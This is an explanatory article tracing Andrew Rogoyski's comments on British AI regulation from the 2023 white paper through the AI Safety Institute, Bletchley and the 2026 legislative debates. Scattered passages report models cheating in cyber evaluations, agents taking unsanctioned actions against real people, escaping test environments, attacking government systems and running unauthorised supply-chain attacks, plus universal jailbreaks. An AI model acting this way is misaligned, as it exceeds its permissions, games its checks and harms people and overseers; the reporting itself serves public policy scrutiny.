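# Andrew Rogoyski on the UK's approach to AI regulation and policy

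## Britain's decision to regulate AI without a new law, and Rogoyski's part in the debate

Andrew Rogoyski is director of innovation and partnerships at the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, part of the University of Surrey, and has commented on British AI policy since 2023. He welcomes the technology and wants the state to invest in it. In January 2025 he called AI "probably, the most powerful technology humans will ever develop". He also argued in 2023 and 2024 that Britain needed firmer rules for AI soon, which put him at odds with a government that had chosen to regulate AI without a new law.

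He came to the subject as a physicist and engineer. According to his staff profile, the University of Surrey's *Andrew Rogoyski*, he took a doctorate in laser-generated plasmas and then worked for several defence, space and security companies. At the first, the software firm Logica, he helped build an expert system for sonar that applied rules drawn from human specialists and printed out the reasoning behind each conclusion. In an oral-history interview, Archives of IT's *Andrew Rogoyski Full Interview Transcript* (2023), he contrasted it with modern neural networks, whose workings nobody can readily trace. If such a network wrongly refuses a mortgage or crashes a car, he said, it is hard, and often impossible, to explain and correct the fault.

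Rogoyski's closest involvement with policy was a secondment of about two years to the Cabinet Office, on the team that ran the national cyber security programme. He wrote the first British strategy for exporting cyber security products and helped draft the first export controls on them. Officials who were used to stopping "green boxes" at a border now had to control software that anyone could supply from anywhere. Some of it, such as tools for profiling people on social media, had an innocent commercial purpose but could also serve a repressive state. Rogoyski remembered the programme as good policymaking because ministers backed it and it involved every department, from tax to health, rather than just the intelligence agencies. He didn't compare it with AI policy at that point, but his complaint about AI policy later in the same interview also centred on coordination.

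Rogoyski (2025) gave his fullest statement of interests at the end of *The UK government wants to unleash AI’s huge potential*, an essay for The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. He disclosed that his department receives AI research money from UKRI, the main public funder of research in Britain, that he informally advises techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and that he sits on NatWest bank's Technology Advisory Board. The UKRI money deserves some weight when he calls for more public spending on AI, since his department could gain from it. The techUK link is a poor guide to his opinions. Katherine Holden of techUK told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that her organisation broadly supported the government's approach and wanted regulation decided sector by sector, an arrangement Rogoyski attacked.

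That essay and the interview are the only long pieces in a small record. The rest consists of press quotations and short comments collected by the Science Media Centre, an independent press office that gathers scientists' reactions to the news for journalists. These comments are good evidence of what he thought worth saying about an announcement at the time, but weak evidence of his views on anything he left out. When a reporter prints only one sentence of a comment, the quotation also reflects the reporter's choice of what to stress. The comments do not set out a draft law or a detailed scheme of regulation. In its *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*, the Science Media Centre noted under his comment of February 2024 that it had received no reply to its request for declared interests. This was ordinary, as only one of the seven experts in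 its later *expert reaction to the government’s AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which did not include Rogoyski, replied.

### The white paper of March 2023

A white paper is a document in which a British government sets out its policy, often ahead of legislation. The Conservative government of Rishi Sunak presented this one, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It contained five principles for AI in every part of the economy:

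- Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably, and those responsible should keep checking for risks throughout a system's life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and why an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that matches the risk, how it reaches its decisions.
- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes.
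- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The government gave these principles no statutory force. It asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) for discrimination, and others in their own fields. This is called sector-led regulation. Under statutory regulation, an Act of Parliament would set duties for AI that a regulator or court could enforce. The difference is limited, because sector regulators already enforce Acts of Parliament, including when a company breaks data protection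 law with an AI system. But no one could enforce the principles themselves, and the government said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

Ministers decided against a new law because they feared that rigid requirements would hold back innovation and then go out of date. They also thought risk depended on how a system was used, so a chatbot handling queries for a clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. They expected regulators who knew each sector to judge this better than a new AI regulator, which they thought would "introduce complexity and confusion". Ministers wanted evidence before legislating, too, and cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance that had warned against rushed attempts to regulate. Their approach was consistent with the government's position in 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee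 that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate at that stage (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*).

The plan left room for a limited law. After a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", the UK Government expected to require regulators by law to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the system worked without this duty. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could then decide that its sector needed no action. The duty would put no new obligation on companies that build AI. Meanwhile, a team inside government, also without power over companies, would keep a register of AI risks, look for gaps between regulators and help them to agree.

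### How it would work for a recruitment tool

In one of the white paper's examples of how the arrangement would work, a fictional firm called Good AI Recruitment Limited uses software to shortlist candidates from their application forms. The software could mark women down because it learned from past hiring decisions in which few women got engineering jobs.

The Equality Act 2010, which the EHRC oversees, applies because it forbids discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program does the sorting. Data protection law, which the ICO oversees, also applies because application forms contain personal data. The firm must process that data fairly, and the law restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone. The firm is also an employment agency, so it falls under the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate too. The government planned to encourage the three regulators to write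 joint guidance on matters such as how to test for bias, what to tell candidates and how a rejected candidate could complain.

Although a good deal of law applies, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) listed recruitment among the activities that regulators do not comprehensively monitor, even within regulated sectors. The institute, an independent research body, had also commissioned a legal analysis, which found that people harmed by AI-informed decisions often lacked adequate protection or a realistic way to get redress.

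The case is harder when the recruitment firm has not built the software from scratch. Suppose it rents a large language model, a general-purpose system trained on huge quantities of text, from a company in California, and the bias comes from that model. The Californian company is not an employment agency and has shortlisted nobody. It may have to answer to the ICO for personal data in its training material, but no British regulator is responsible for checking whether its model is fit to be built into hiring tools, medical software and banking services alike. The UK Government conceded that such models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. It still judged specific action premature, and it worried that placing too much responsibility on the models' developers would hamper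 innovation. It went only as far as raising the possibility of compulsory reporting for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

The Ada Lovelace Institute saw this as a central weakness. Many regulators can examine a technology only when it is sold or used, so responsibility tends to fall on the organisation using the tool, in this example the recruitment firm. That firm may be unable to inspect the model, let alone fix it.

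### Europe and the United States

The European Union chose to legislate. Its AI Act, still a draft in March 2023 and law since 2024, bans a few practices and sets duties for other systems according to their risk. Tools for selecting job candidates are on its high-risk list, so anyone who places one on the market must manage its risks, document it and design it for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to the firms that build on them, and developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks. The Californian company in the example would therefore have obligations if it offered its model in the EU. Legislating also makes the rules somewhat rigid. Roberts and colleagues pointed out in May 2023 that large language models had already forced legislators to revise the draft, and that changes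 would be much harder once it became law.

The United States had no general federal AI law when the white paper appeared. Agencies applied existing law in their own fields. The White House had published a statement of the protections people should expect from AI, but the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that it had no legal standing in itself. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Some states, including California, have passed their own AI laws.

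### Rogoyski's objections

Rogoyski gave his interview to the Archives of IT on 30 March 2023, the day after the white paper came out. The interviewer suggested that Britain's softer rules were the start of a dangerous race to the bottom, and he agreed. The question was leading and he was speaking off the cuff, but he gave his own reasons. He called the policy "misjudged", which had surprised him because he thought officials had been doing serious work on the subject. He mentioned that he and his colleagues had contributed to government consultations.

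One of the two faults he found was delay. He said the government was "kicking the can down the road" by handing the problem to regulators and saying that it might compel them to deal with it in a couple of years. This is a fair summary of the statutory duty, but it omits the central team that was to track risks in the meantime. Carnegie UK (2024), a charitable foundation, made the same point more strongly in its response to the white paper, calling the "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed" because harms would be entrenched long before regulators had gathered the evidence to act on them.

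He thought the other fault, the division by sector, was the bigger one. AI "doesn't operate within sectors", he said, and it was "a nonsense" for healthcare and finance to have different regimes for the same technology. The government answered that it meant to regulate uses, and that the same technology carries different risks in different settings. Roberts and colleagues saw merit in this, since close scrutiny makes sense for a high-risk medical decision and much less so for supply-chain logistics, and regulators working separately can come up with rules that a single statute would miss. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *academy comments on new ai white paper* likewise welcomed the five principles as covering the core requirements of well-governed AI.

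The government's argument was probably stronger for tools with one purpose, since a scanner that reads mammograms and a program that prices car insurance have little in common that a shared rulebook would capture. Rogoyski's objection is much stronger for general-purpose models, because any defect in a model may affect both a hospital and a bank that use it, and the government admitted that no single regulator was in charge of them. Roberts and colleagues, who were more sympathetic to the sector-led approach than he was, also saw the greatest danger in these models.

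Some of his comparisons with other countries were more accurate than others. He said that the EU had considered a more federated system and rejected it as impractical, and the European Commission did weigh a sector-by-sector option in 2021 before proposing a single law. He was also right that China was writing firmer rules, though these were for particular applications such as recommender systems and generative AI. His claim that Britain was out of step with the United States was hard to support in March 2023, because the US government was relying on existing agencies and voluntary guidance much as Britain was.

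Rogoyski described what he wanted in place of the white paper only in general terms. He wanted "guiderails" for industry, advice from academics, and people who could be held accountable for negligence and shortcuts, but he did not say who should have which duties. He was worried about more than biased shortlists and refused mortgages. That same week, more than a thousand people had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Rogoyski told the Archives of IT that he had tried to sign it but the servers had crashed. He took the letter as a call for "a cold hard look" before the next generation of models. He accepted that people disagreed about whether humans might lose control of an advanced AI, but he thought the possibility had to be treated very seriously. The white paper mentioned that possibility briefly,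 as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that the government's central team would monitor.

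## Autumn 2023: the AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Declaration

On 26 October, seven months after the white paper, Sunak (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. The government created it to examine the general-purpose models that no single regulator covered. Sunak complained that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He still declined to legislate, asking how ministers could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand".

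The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team in which ministers had already invested £100 million. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safer, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. It had no power to compel anyone, and ministers wrote that it was "not a regulator", that sharing information would be voluntary, and that it would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for any decision to release one.

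### Rogoyski's three tests

Rogoyski called the institute "a welcome development", especially because it was going to publish its evaluations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, he said its viability would depend on whether it could get access to the AI being developed in the US, China and other countries, evaluate systems quickly, and "actually influence global deployments".

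These were sensible things to ask of a body with no legal powers. Without access, it would have to take a company's word about a model. If it worked slowly, it would report on models that millions of people were already using. Without influence, it could find a serious fault and the company could still release the model.

He also complained that "literally hundreds of organisations" had published principles for AI while making very little progress in "making them stick". To apply the principle that hiring software should be fair, for example, an organisation has to choose a measure of fairness, test the software against it and hold the product back if it fails. Rogoyski hoped the institute would find practical ways to do this. He didn't mention the white paper's own five principles here.

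Other experts in the same collection disagreed about the announcement's value. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath found it "comforting" that Britain would not rush to regulate, since researchers were divided on whether AI threatened human existence. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected that the plan would identify problems without any mechanism to limit the harm. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham thought requiring an external evaluation before a model could be approved for release would be better than leaving companies to regulate themselves. Her proposal would have secured both access and influence, at least for models released in Britain, but Rogoyski did not ask for anything so specific.

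He was more worried about advanced AI than Tayyar Madabushi was. He said that recent language models had brought "truly intelligent machines" a step closer, and that powerful systems would need to be aligned with human interests, which "nobody knows how to do" yet. But he said of misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states that "the problem isn't AI, it's bad people." He accepted that a model might help such people make weapons, but pointed out that filtering out dangerous information is technically difficult and that someone has to decide what the public may not know.

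### The Bletchley Declaration

A week after the speech, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the centre of British codebreaking in the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration that was not legally binding. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm, named cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern, and resolved to work together to understand the risks. They said the developers of the most powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

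In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration*, Rogoyski welcomed the text but said it "falls short of binding arrangements" to control and shape the AI that companies were developing so quickly. He thought the British institute and its new American counterpart were "a sensible step forward", but feared that by the time they were established and understood how to operate, "the world of AI will have already moved on". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British taskforce, had described how much more powerful AI was likely to become in 2024. Rogoyski took this as a reason to go beyond "good intentions and fine principles", and to do it faster than many policymakers were used to.

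Robert Trager of the University of Oxford made much the same criticism in more legal detail. He saw the declaration as a sign that governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient", and noted that President Biden's executive order that week had created binding requirements. Sean O'Heigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was more optimistic because countries from Kenya to China had agreed that the risks were significant. He thought this showed more room for cooperation than people often assumed, but that the real test would be the concrete steps that followed.

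The two-day Bletchley summit was never likely to produce a treaty, and a declaration with enforceable duties would probably have attracted fewer signatures. But as Rogoyski pointed out, broad agreement on the risks gave no government the means to stop the release of a dangerous AI system.

Rogoyski's comment also contained his clearest statement of what he wanted instead. He agreed with Věra Jourová, who represented the EU, that governments should consider risk and benefit together rather than choose between them. He added that reaping the rewards of AI would require controls, "technically and legislatively, ideally in international accord".

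A technical control changes the system, for instance by training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, while a legislative control imposes a legal duty, such as testing a model before release. Rogoyski did not explain why he wanted both, but the reasons are fairly clear. A law requiring safe models achieves little if engineers don't know how to build them, and companies can drop technical safeguards that hurt sales unless they are required to keep them. The word "ideally" suggests that he preferred international agreement but didn't think the UK had to wait for it before acting. In February 2024 he made a fuller case for legislating soon.

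### Money, a new name and the Paris summit

When the government promised to strengthen the institute in January 2025, Rogoyski replied that its resources were "dwarfed by the scale and pace" of companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries' dependence on foreign AI that he wrote with the Surrey cyber security professor Alan Woodward, reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026. That is roughly 500 times the £100 million that the British taskforce started with.

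The comparison makes the institute look weaker than it is, because testing a model costs far less than building one. In the same paper, one full attempt by a model at a simulated attack on a company's network cost about £65. But the AI Security Institute, as the body is now called, found in 2026 that AI agents could do more when testers let them use more computing power, so a tester on a tight budget may underestimate what a model can do.

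The institute took its new name on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh had predicted in October 2023 that the institute would concentrate on narrow national security threats, probably in close collaboration with the dominant companies. The institute has largely moved in the direction he predicted, although it has continued to study some wider effects, such as whether chatbots misinform voters.

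That same week, at a summit in Paris, Britain and the United States declined to sign a statement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that dozens of countries signed, including France, China and India. The British government cited concerns about national security and global governance, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Rogoyski does not appear to have commented publicly on the new name or the Paris summit, and his preference in 2023 for international agreement is not evidence of what he thought about either.

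### The institute's record up to December 2026

Rogoyski set out his three tests in one sentence and didn't say what would count as passing them. He does not seem to have returned to them in public, so any verdict on the institute's record is someone else's.

The institute has had good access to American companies' models. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI policies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models the institute examines before and after release.

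Access to Chinese models has been more limited. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. By July 2026 the institute had published results for three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so testing them does not require the developer's trust. The institute does not appear to have examined any Chinese model before the model's launch.

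The institute's early access to American models depends on the goodwill of the companies, which could stop cooperating if they disliked its findings. The founding paper provided for voluntary information-sharing, companies accepted a testing agreement at Bletchley, and the government has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers. In September 2025 the institute was still describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

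Its speed in publishing has varied a good deal, as some of its better-known tests show.

| Model | Developer | When the institute had it | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, US | Before release | November 2024, four weeks after release |
| o1 | OpenAI, US | Before release | December 2024, about two weeks after release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, US | Before release | November 2025, two days after release |
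| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | After release | July 2026, about three months after release |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | After launch | July 2026, one week after launch |

These intervals measure time to publication, and the companies may have had the results much sooner. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute in December 2025, acknowledged that until then the institute had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. techUK (2024) had noted early on that the institute would publish only selected portions of its evaluations and withhold sensitive material. There are good reasons to withhold some of it, since a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous, but the public still received less than Rogoyski seems to have expected when he praised the plan to publish.

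The British institute was testing unreleased models within about three months of its launch, so Rogoyski's fear that AI would move on before the institutes knew how to operate was too pessimistic in its case. Keeping up with AI has been harder, and in May 2026 the institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. In July it found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Soon afterwards it disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It tightened the security of its testing in response, and said in October that work remained to be done.

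Influence is the hardest of the three to judge, because companies rarely explain what changed their minds. The institute has affected products. Beaumont reported that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities in their safeguards, including new "universal" jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the findings with strengthening safeguards and helping companies make deployment decisions. But neither Beaumont nor the government named a release that the institute had stopped or delayed, and no such case had become public by December 2026.

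GPT-6 Astra shows how limited that influence can be. OpenAI (2026) released the model while acknowledging that it was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. On 28 September the institute reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victims rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The next day OpenAI published details of "always-on agents" powered by the same model. The finding may have led to changes that OpenAI did not announce, and simulation results don't prove that the company should have withdrawn the model, but the decision was OpenAI's alone.

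The institute has even less influence over open-weight models. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart came out four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They had no authority to make Moonshot fix this, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

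By August 2026, Rogoyski was treating the institute as a national asset. He and Woodward cited its assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence and counted the institute among the sources of "evaluation capacity" that Britain was right to pay for. They argued that countries without frontier developers most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain.

Woodward and Rogoyski also drew on the institute's report of its own testing incident in a joint comment later that year, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*. Anthropic had called for AI companies to slow down together in a way that others could verify. They welcomed the idea and said that "independent scrutiny of training practice should be the price of it". Such scrutiny would go further than anything the institute was set up to do, because an outside examiner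 would see how a company trains a model as well as how the finished model behaves.

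## February 2024: his case against waiting to legislate

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, ministers replied to the consultation on their March 2023 white paper and kept its sector-led approach. The government offered regulators £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI and asked some of them to publish their plans by 30 April.

Ministers had changed their minds most about general-purpose models. A year earlier they had thought it premature to take specific action on these models. Now they wrote that many regulators "can struggle to enforce existing rules" on the companies that design and train the most powerful models, and they set out a case for future binding requirements on those few companies.

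They illustrated the problem with another fictional hiring tool. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies Ltd buys biased shortlisting software, which a British company built on a foreign model. If a rejected candidate claimed discrimination, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, and occasionally the software company. The candidate would struggle to hold the foreign developer liable under equality law, so the developer might have little legal reason to fix the bias, even though it is best able to do so.

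The government also doubted that voluntary promises would always be enough. Seven frontier AI companies had published their safety policies at its request before the Bletchley summit. But they were competing intensely, and ministers accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would be harder to run if more firms began building frontier models. Ministers expected every country to want mandatory rules eventually.

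Even so, the government decided to legislate only "once understanding of risk has matured", because acting sooner might hold back useful technology and leave the country unable to adapt to new risks. "We are going to take our time to get this right," it wrote. It gave no date and didn't explain how anyone would know when understanding had matured enough.

### Rogoyski's argument

Rogoyski based much of his reply on these concessions. In his comment to the Science Media Centre, he quoted the passage about enforcement and said it highlighted Britain's "lack of sovereign control" over the big AI companies, most of which are American or Chinese. Sovereign control means a state's ability to decide how companies build and deploy the AI used on its territory.

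He next argued that businesses, government organisations "and even schools" in Britain had already adopted generative AI (which produces text, images or other material on request) "with no UK controls in place". Taken literally, this was wrong, because a school that puts pupils' personal details into a chatbot has to obey data protection law, and the government had published guidance on generative AI for its own departments. But the gap he had in mind was real, since these rules applied to the school or department rather than to the model itself.

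He then questioned the plan to legislate later, saying, "I'm not sure we should wait for AI risks to mature." Ministers had proposed waiting for the understanding of risks to mature, not the risks themselves, and had set up the AI Safety Institute to improve that understanding without waiting for accidents. But his description is fairer than it looks, because testers can discover only some of what a model will do once millions of people use it. Part of the understanding would probably have to come from harm that had already happened. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham had made this point in October 2023, when she said that "we can't afford to wait until we've seen evidence of harm". She thought this was especially true of openly released models, because nobody can track how people use them.

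Rogoyski also thought regulating AI had an urgency "that isn't coming across" in the government's response. He predicted that AI providers would face no statutory obligations before the election, that a new government would need months to decide what to do, and that the delay would last "a couple of years". Andrew Garrett, president of the Royal Statistical Society, agreed that regulation was urgent, but he welcomed the response and saw the April deadline for regulators as a good sign.

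In March 2023 Rogoyski's main complaint was that Britain was dividing AI regulation by sector. He did not repeat it in February 2024, and he welcomed work on bias in AI by two of the existing regulators, the ICO and the EHRC. This made his case stronger, because he no longer had to show that the sector-led approach was a mistake. As the government itself pointed out, a country can keep its sector regulators and also put duties on developers. But he still did not say what those duties should be. His doubts about waiting also got less attention than his other points. ITPro's *Industry calls for tighter AI controls amid UK's 'agile' approach to regulation* quoted him on enforcement and on Britain's low spending on AI, but not on waiting to legislate.

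### The case for waiting

Several experts thought the government was right to rely on existing regulators. In the same collection of reactions, Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, welcomed the use of their "deep sectoral-level expertise". The medicines regulator, for example, already knows what a safe medical device has to do and can force a manufacturer to take an unsafe one off the market. A new AI regulator would probably need years to match that in medicine alone.

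Asress Gikay, a law academic, makes a more detailed case in Brunel University London's *New study*. He prefers Britain's incremental approach to the EU AI Act because a comprehensive law is very hard to amend and sorts AI systems into fixed categories of risk. He objects that the Act would impose similar standards on a delivery robot in a warehouse, where it is low-risk, and on a city street, where it might injure somebody. He would rather define high risk by a general principle that regulators and judges could apply to each case. But he thinks Britain took "flexibility to the extreme" by giving regulators no duty to apply the white paper's principles, and he wants a central authority with statutory powers to coordinate them. His position is therefore closer to Rogoyski's than one would expect from his opposition to an EU-style law.

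The government was still making a similar argument two years later. The junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI had such a wide range of applications that "the vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

These are good arguments against a general AI law, but they barely address Rogoyski's point about the developers of general-purpose models, whose defects appear in every setting. Narayan also referred only to the "vast majority", which left room to treat the few most powerful models differently, as ministers had suggested in 2024.

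Harish Tayyar Madabushi's objection does apply to developers. In October 2023 the University of Bath researcher told the Science Media Centre that it would be premature to base regulations on "perceived existential threats". Besides the disagreement among researchers, he had a technical reason. His team attributed the surprising abilities of large language models mostly to in-context learning, in which a model works out how to do a task from a few examples. He concluded that making models bigger was unlikely to give them the ability to reason, and that companies could deploy them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities. If he was right, a law against such dangers would have distracted from fraud and fake news.

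Events have gone against this forecast. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners because of its dangerous capabilities, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. His warning about premature rules has held up better than the scientific reasoning behind it. In early 2024 most people knew AI as a chatbot, and a detailed law written then might have been poorly suited to the agents that worry ministers now.

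But a law doesn't have to be detailed. In the same month as Rogoyski's comment, Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, promised a statutory code under which companies would share their test results with the government, tell it when they planned to build systems above a certain level of capability, and test them under independent oversight. Parliament could require all of this without knowing in advance which dangers would turn up. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute cited as a precedent the rules for automated data processing that European legislators wrote in 1995, long before modern AI. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds also said governments didn't have to fully understand AI before considering regulation. He said negotiations should start at once because international agreement would be hard to reach.

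Some peers gave other reasons for caution in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued that Anthropic had sent Mythos to the AI Security Institute for testing because companies have a commercial incentive to be safe, and that more rules would favour large firms over "scrappy upstarts". His second point hardly applies to a law that covers only a handful of giant developers. His first is relevant, but the government had already warned in 2024 that competition could push companies away from safety. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, thought it "really dangerous" to do nothing but didn't want emergency legislation. She asked for a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s. Her model would be thorough and slow, as Parliament did not pass the law that followed Warnock until 1990.

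### How his forecast turned out

Rogoyski correctly predicted that no general duties on AI developers would arrive before the July 2024 election, though this was easy to predict because ministers had just said they were in no hurry. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed that May, came closest to being an exception. It makes companies legally responsible for the self-driving systems they put on the road, but its main provisions were not yet in force at the election.

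Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had tried to legislate sooner. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have created an AI authority to coordinate regulators and put principles much like the white paper's into law. Private members' bills rarely succeed without government support, and this one fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, but that version did not become law either.

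Labour won the election and at first seemed likely to prove Rogoyski too pessimistic. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, Keir Starmer's new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. But *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond, noted that no AI bill was among the many listed, although the press had expected one. Neither the speech nor the briefing notes set out the requirements.

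The bill never came. By February 2026, when Rogoyski's "couple of years" ran out, the government was defending regulation at the point of use. Its next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills but no plans for further AI regulation, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's review of that month's changes. One of the bills would temporarily relax existing rules so that businesses could test AI products.

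In the June debate Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked his own government why it had dropped its promise in favour of a weaker policy. Lord Holmes renewed his call for a law covering every sector, and pointed to young people whom AI screens out of jobs without their knowledge. Lord Harper, a former minister in Sunak's government, opposed a single AI regulator but supported a short law requiring existing regulators to apply the principles. The white paper had proposed much the same duty three years earlier, but the duty still did not exist. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had written a bill to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body, but it did badly in the ballot for debating time.

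Parliament did pass some narrower rules. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, makes it an offence to make or supply an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, or a tool for generating fake intimate images of a person. Both offences apply to companies and individuals. The Act also allows ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots and other AI services that people use to commit certain crimes. Ministers must report on their progress by the end of 2026.

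If these rules count as statutory obligations on AI providers, Rogoyski's estimate was almost exact. But his comment was mainly about the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Act doesn't require them to test their models or report accidents. Nearly three years after he spoke, Britain still has no law that does, so on that reading he was too optimistic. He does not appear to have commented publicly on Lord Holmes's bill or on any of the government's proposals since.

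### The proposals of autumn 2026

Pressure for a law grew after the summer. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found the existing law patchy and confused. It also complained that large developers could pass liability on to less powerful organisations that used their systems, the same problem as with Count Your Pennies Ltd. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reported that the committee's 20 recommendations included a duty of due diligence on developers. Around the same time, news organisations reported that AI agents from American companies had attacked or tried to attack government websites and systems in Australia, Canada and the United States.

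Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, appointed Narayan to the cabinet as AI minister. Narayan first responded that a new law was unnecessary. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he told an audience at the Labour conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

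This was a poor argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that the minister was overstating the position, because a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than a ban. British copyright law also does little about training that happens abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The models that concerned Rogoyski were also mostly foreign, and people in Britain were already using them.

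Within days Narayan was more open to legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he promised in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), but he added that the government would not rely on law alone. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against the risk of losing control of AI. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and he said one possible addition was a provision on reporting near misses. He also told AI companies, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though he had no legal power to enforce this.

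The government tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for ministers to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as much broader. In her account, ministers would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, order developers to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could be covered by the law as a critical supplier. She complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, with perhaps a single day for debate.

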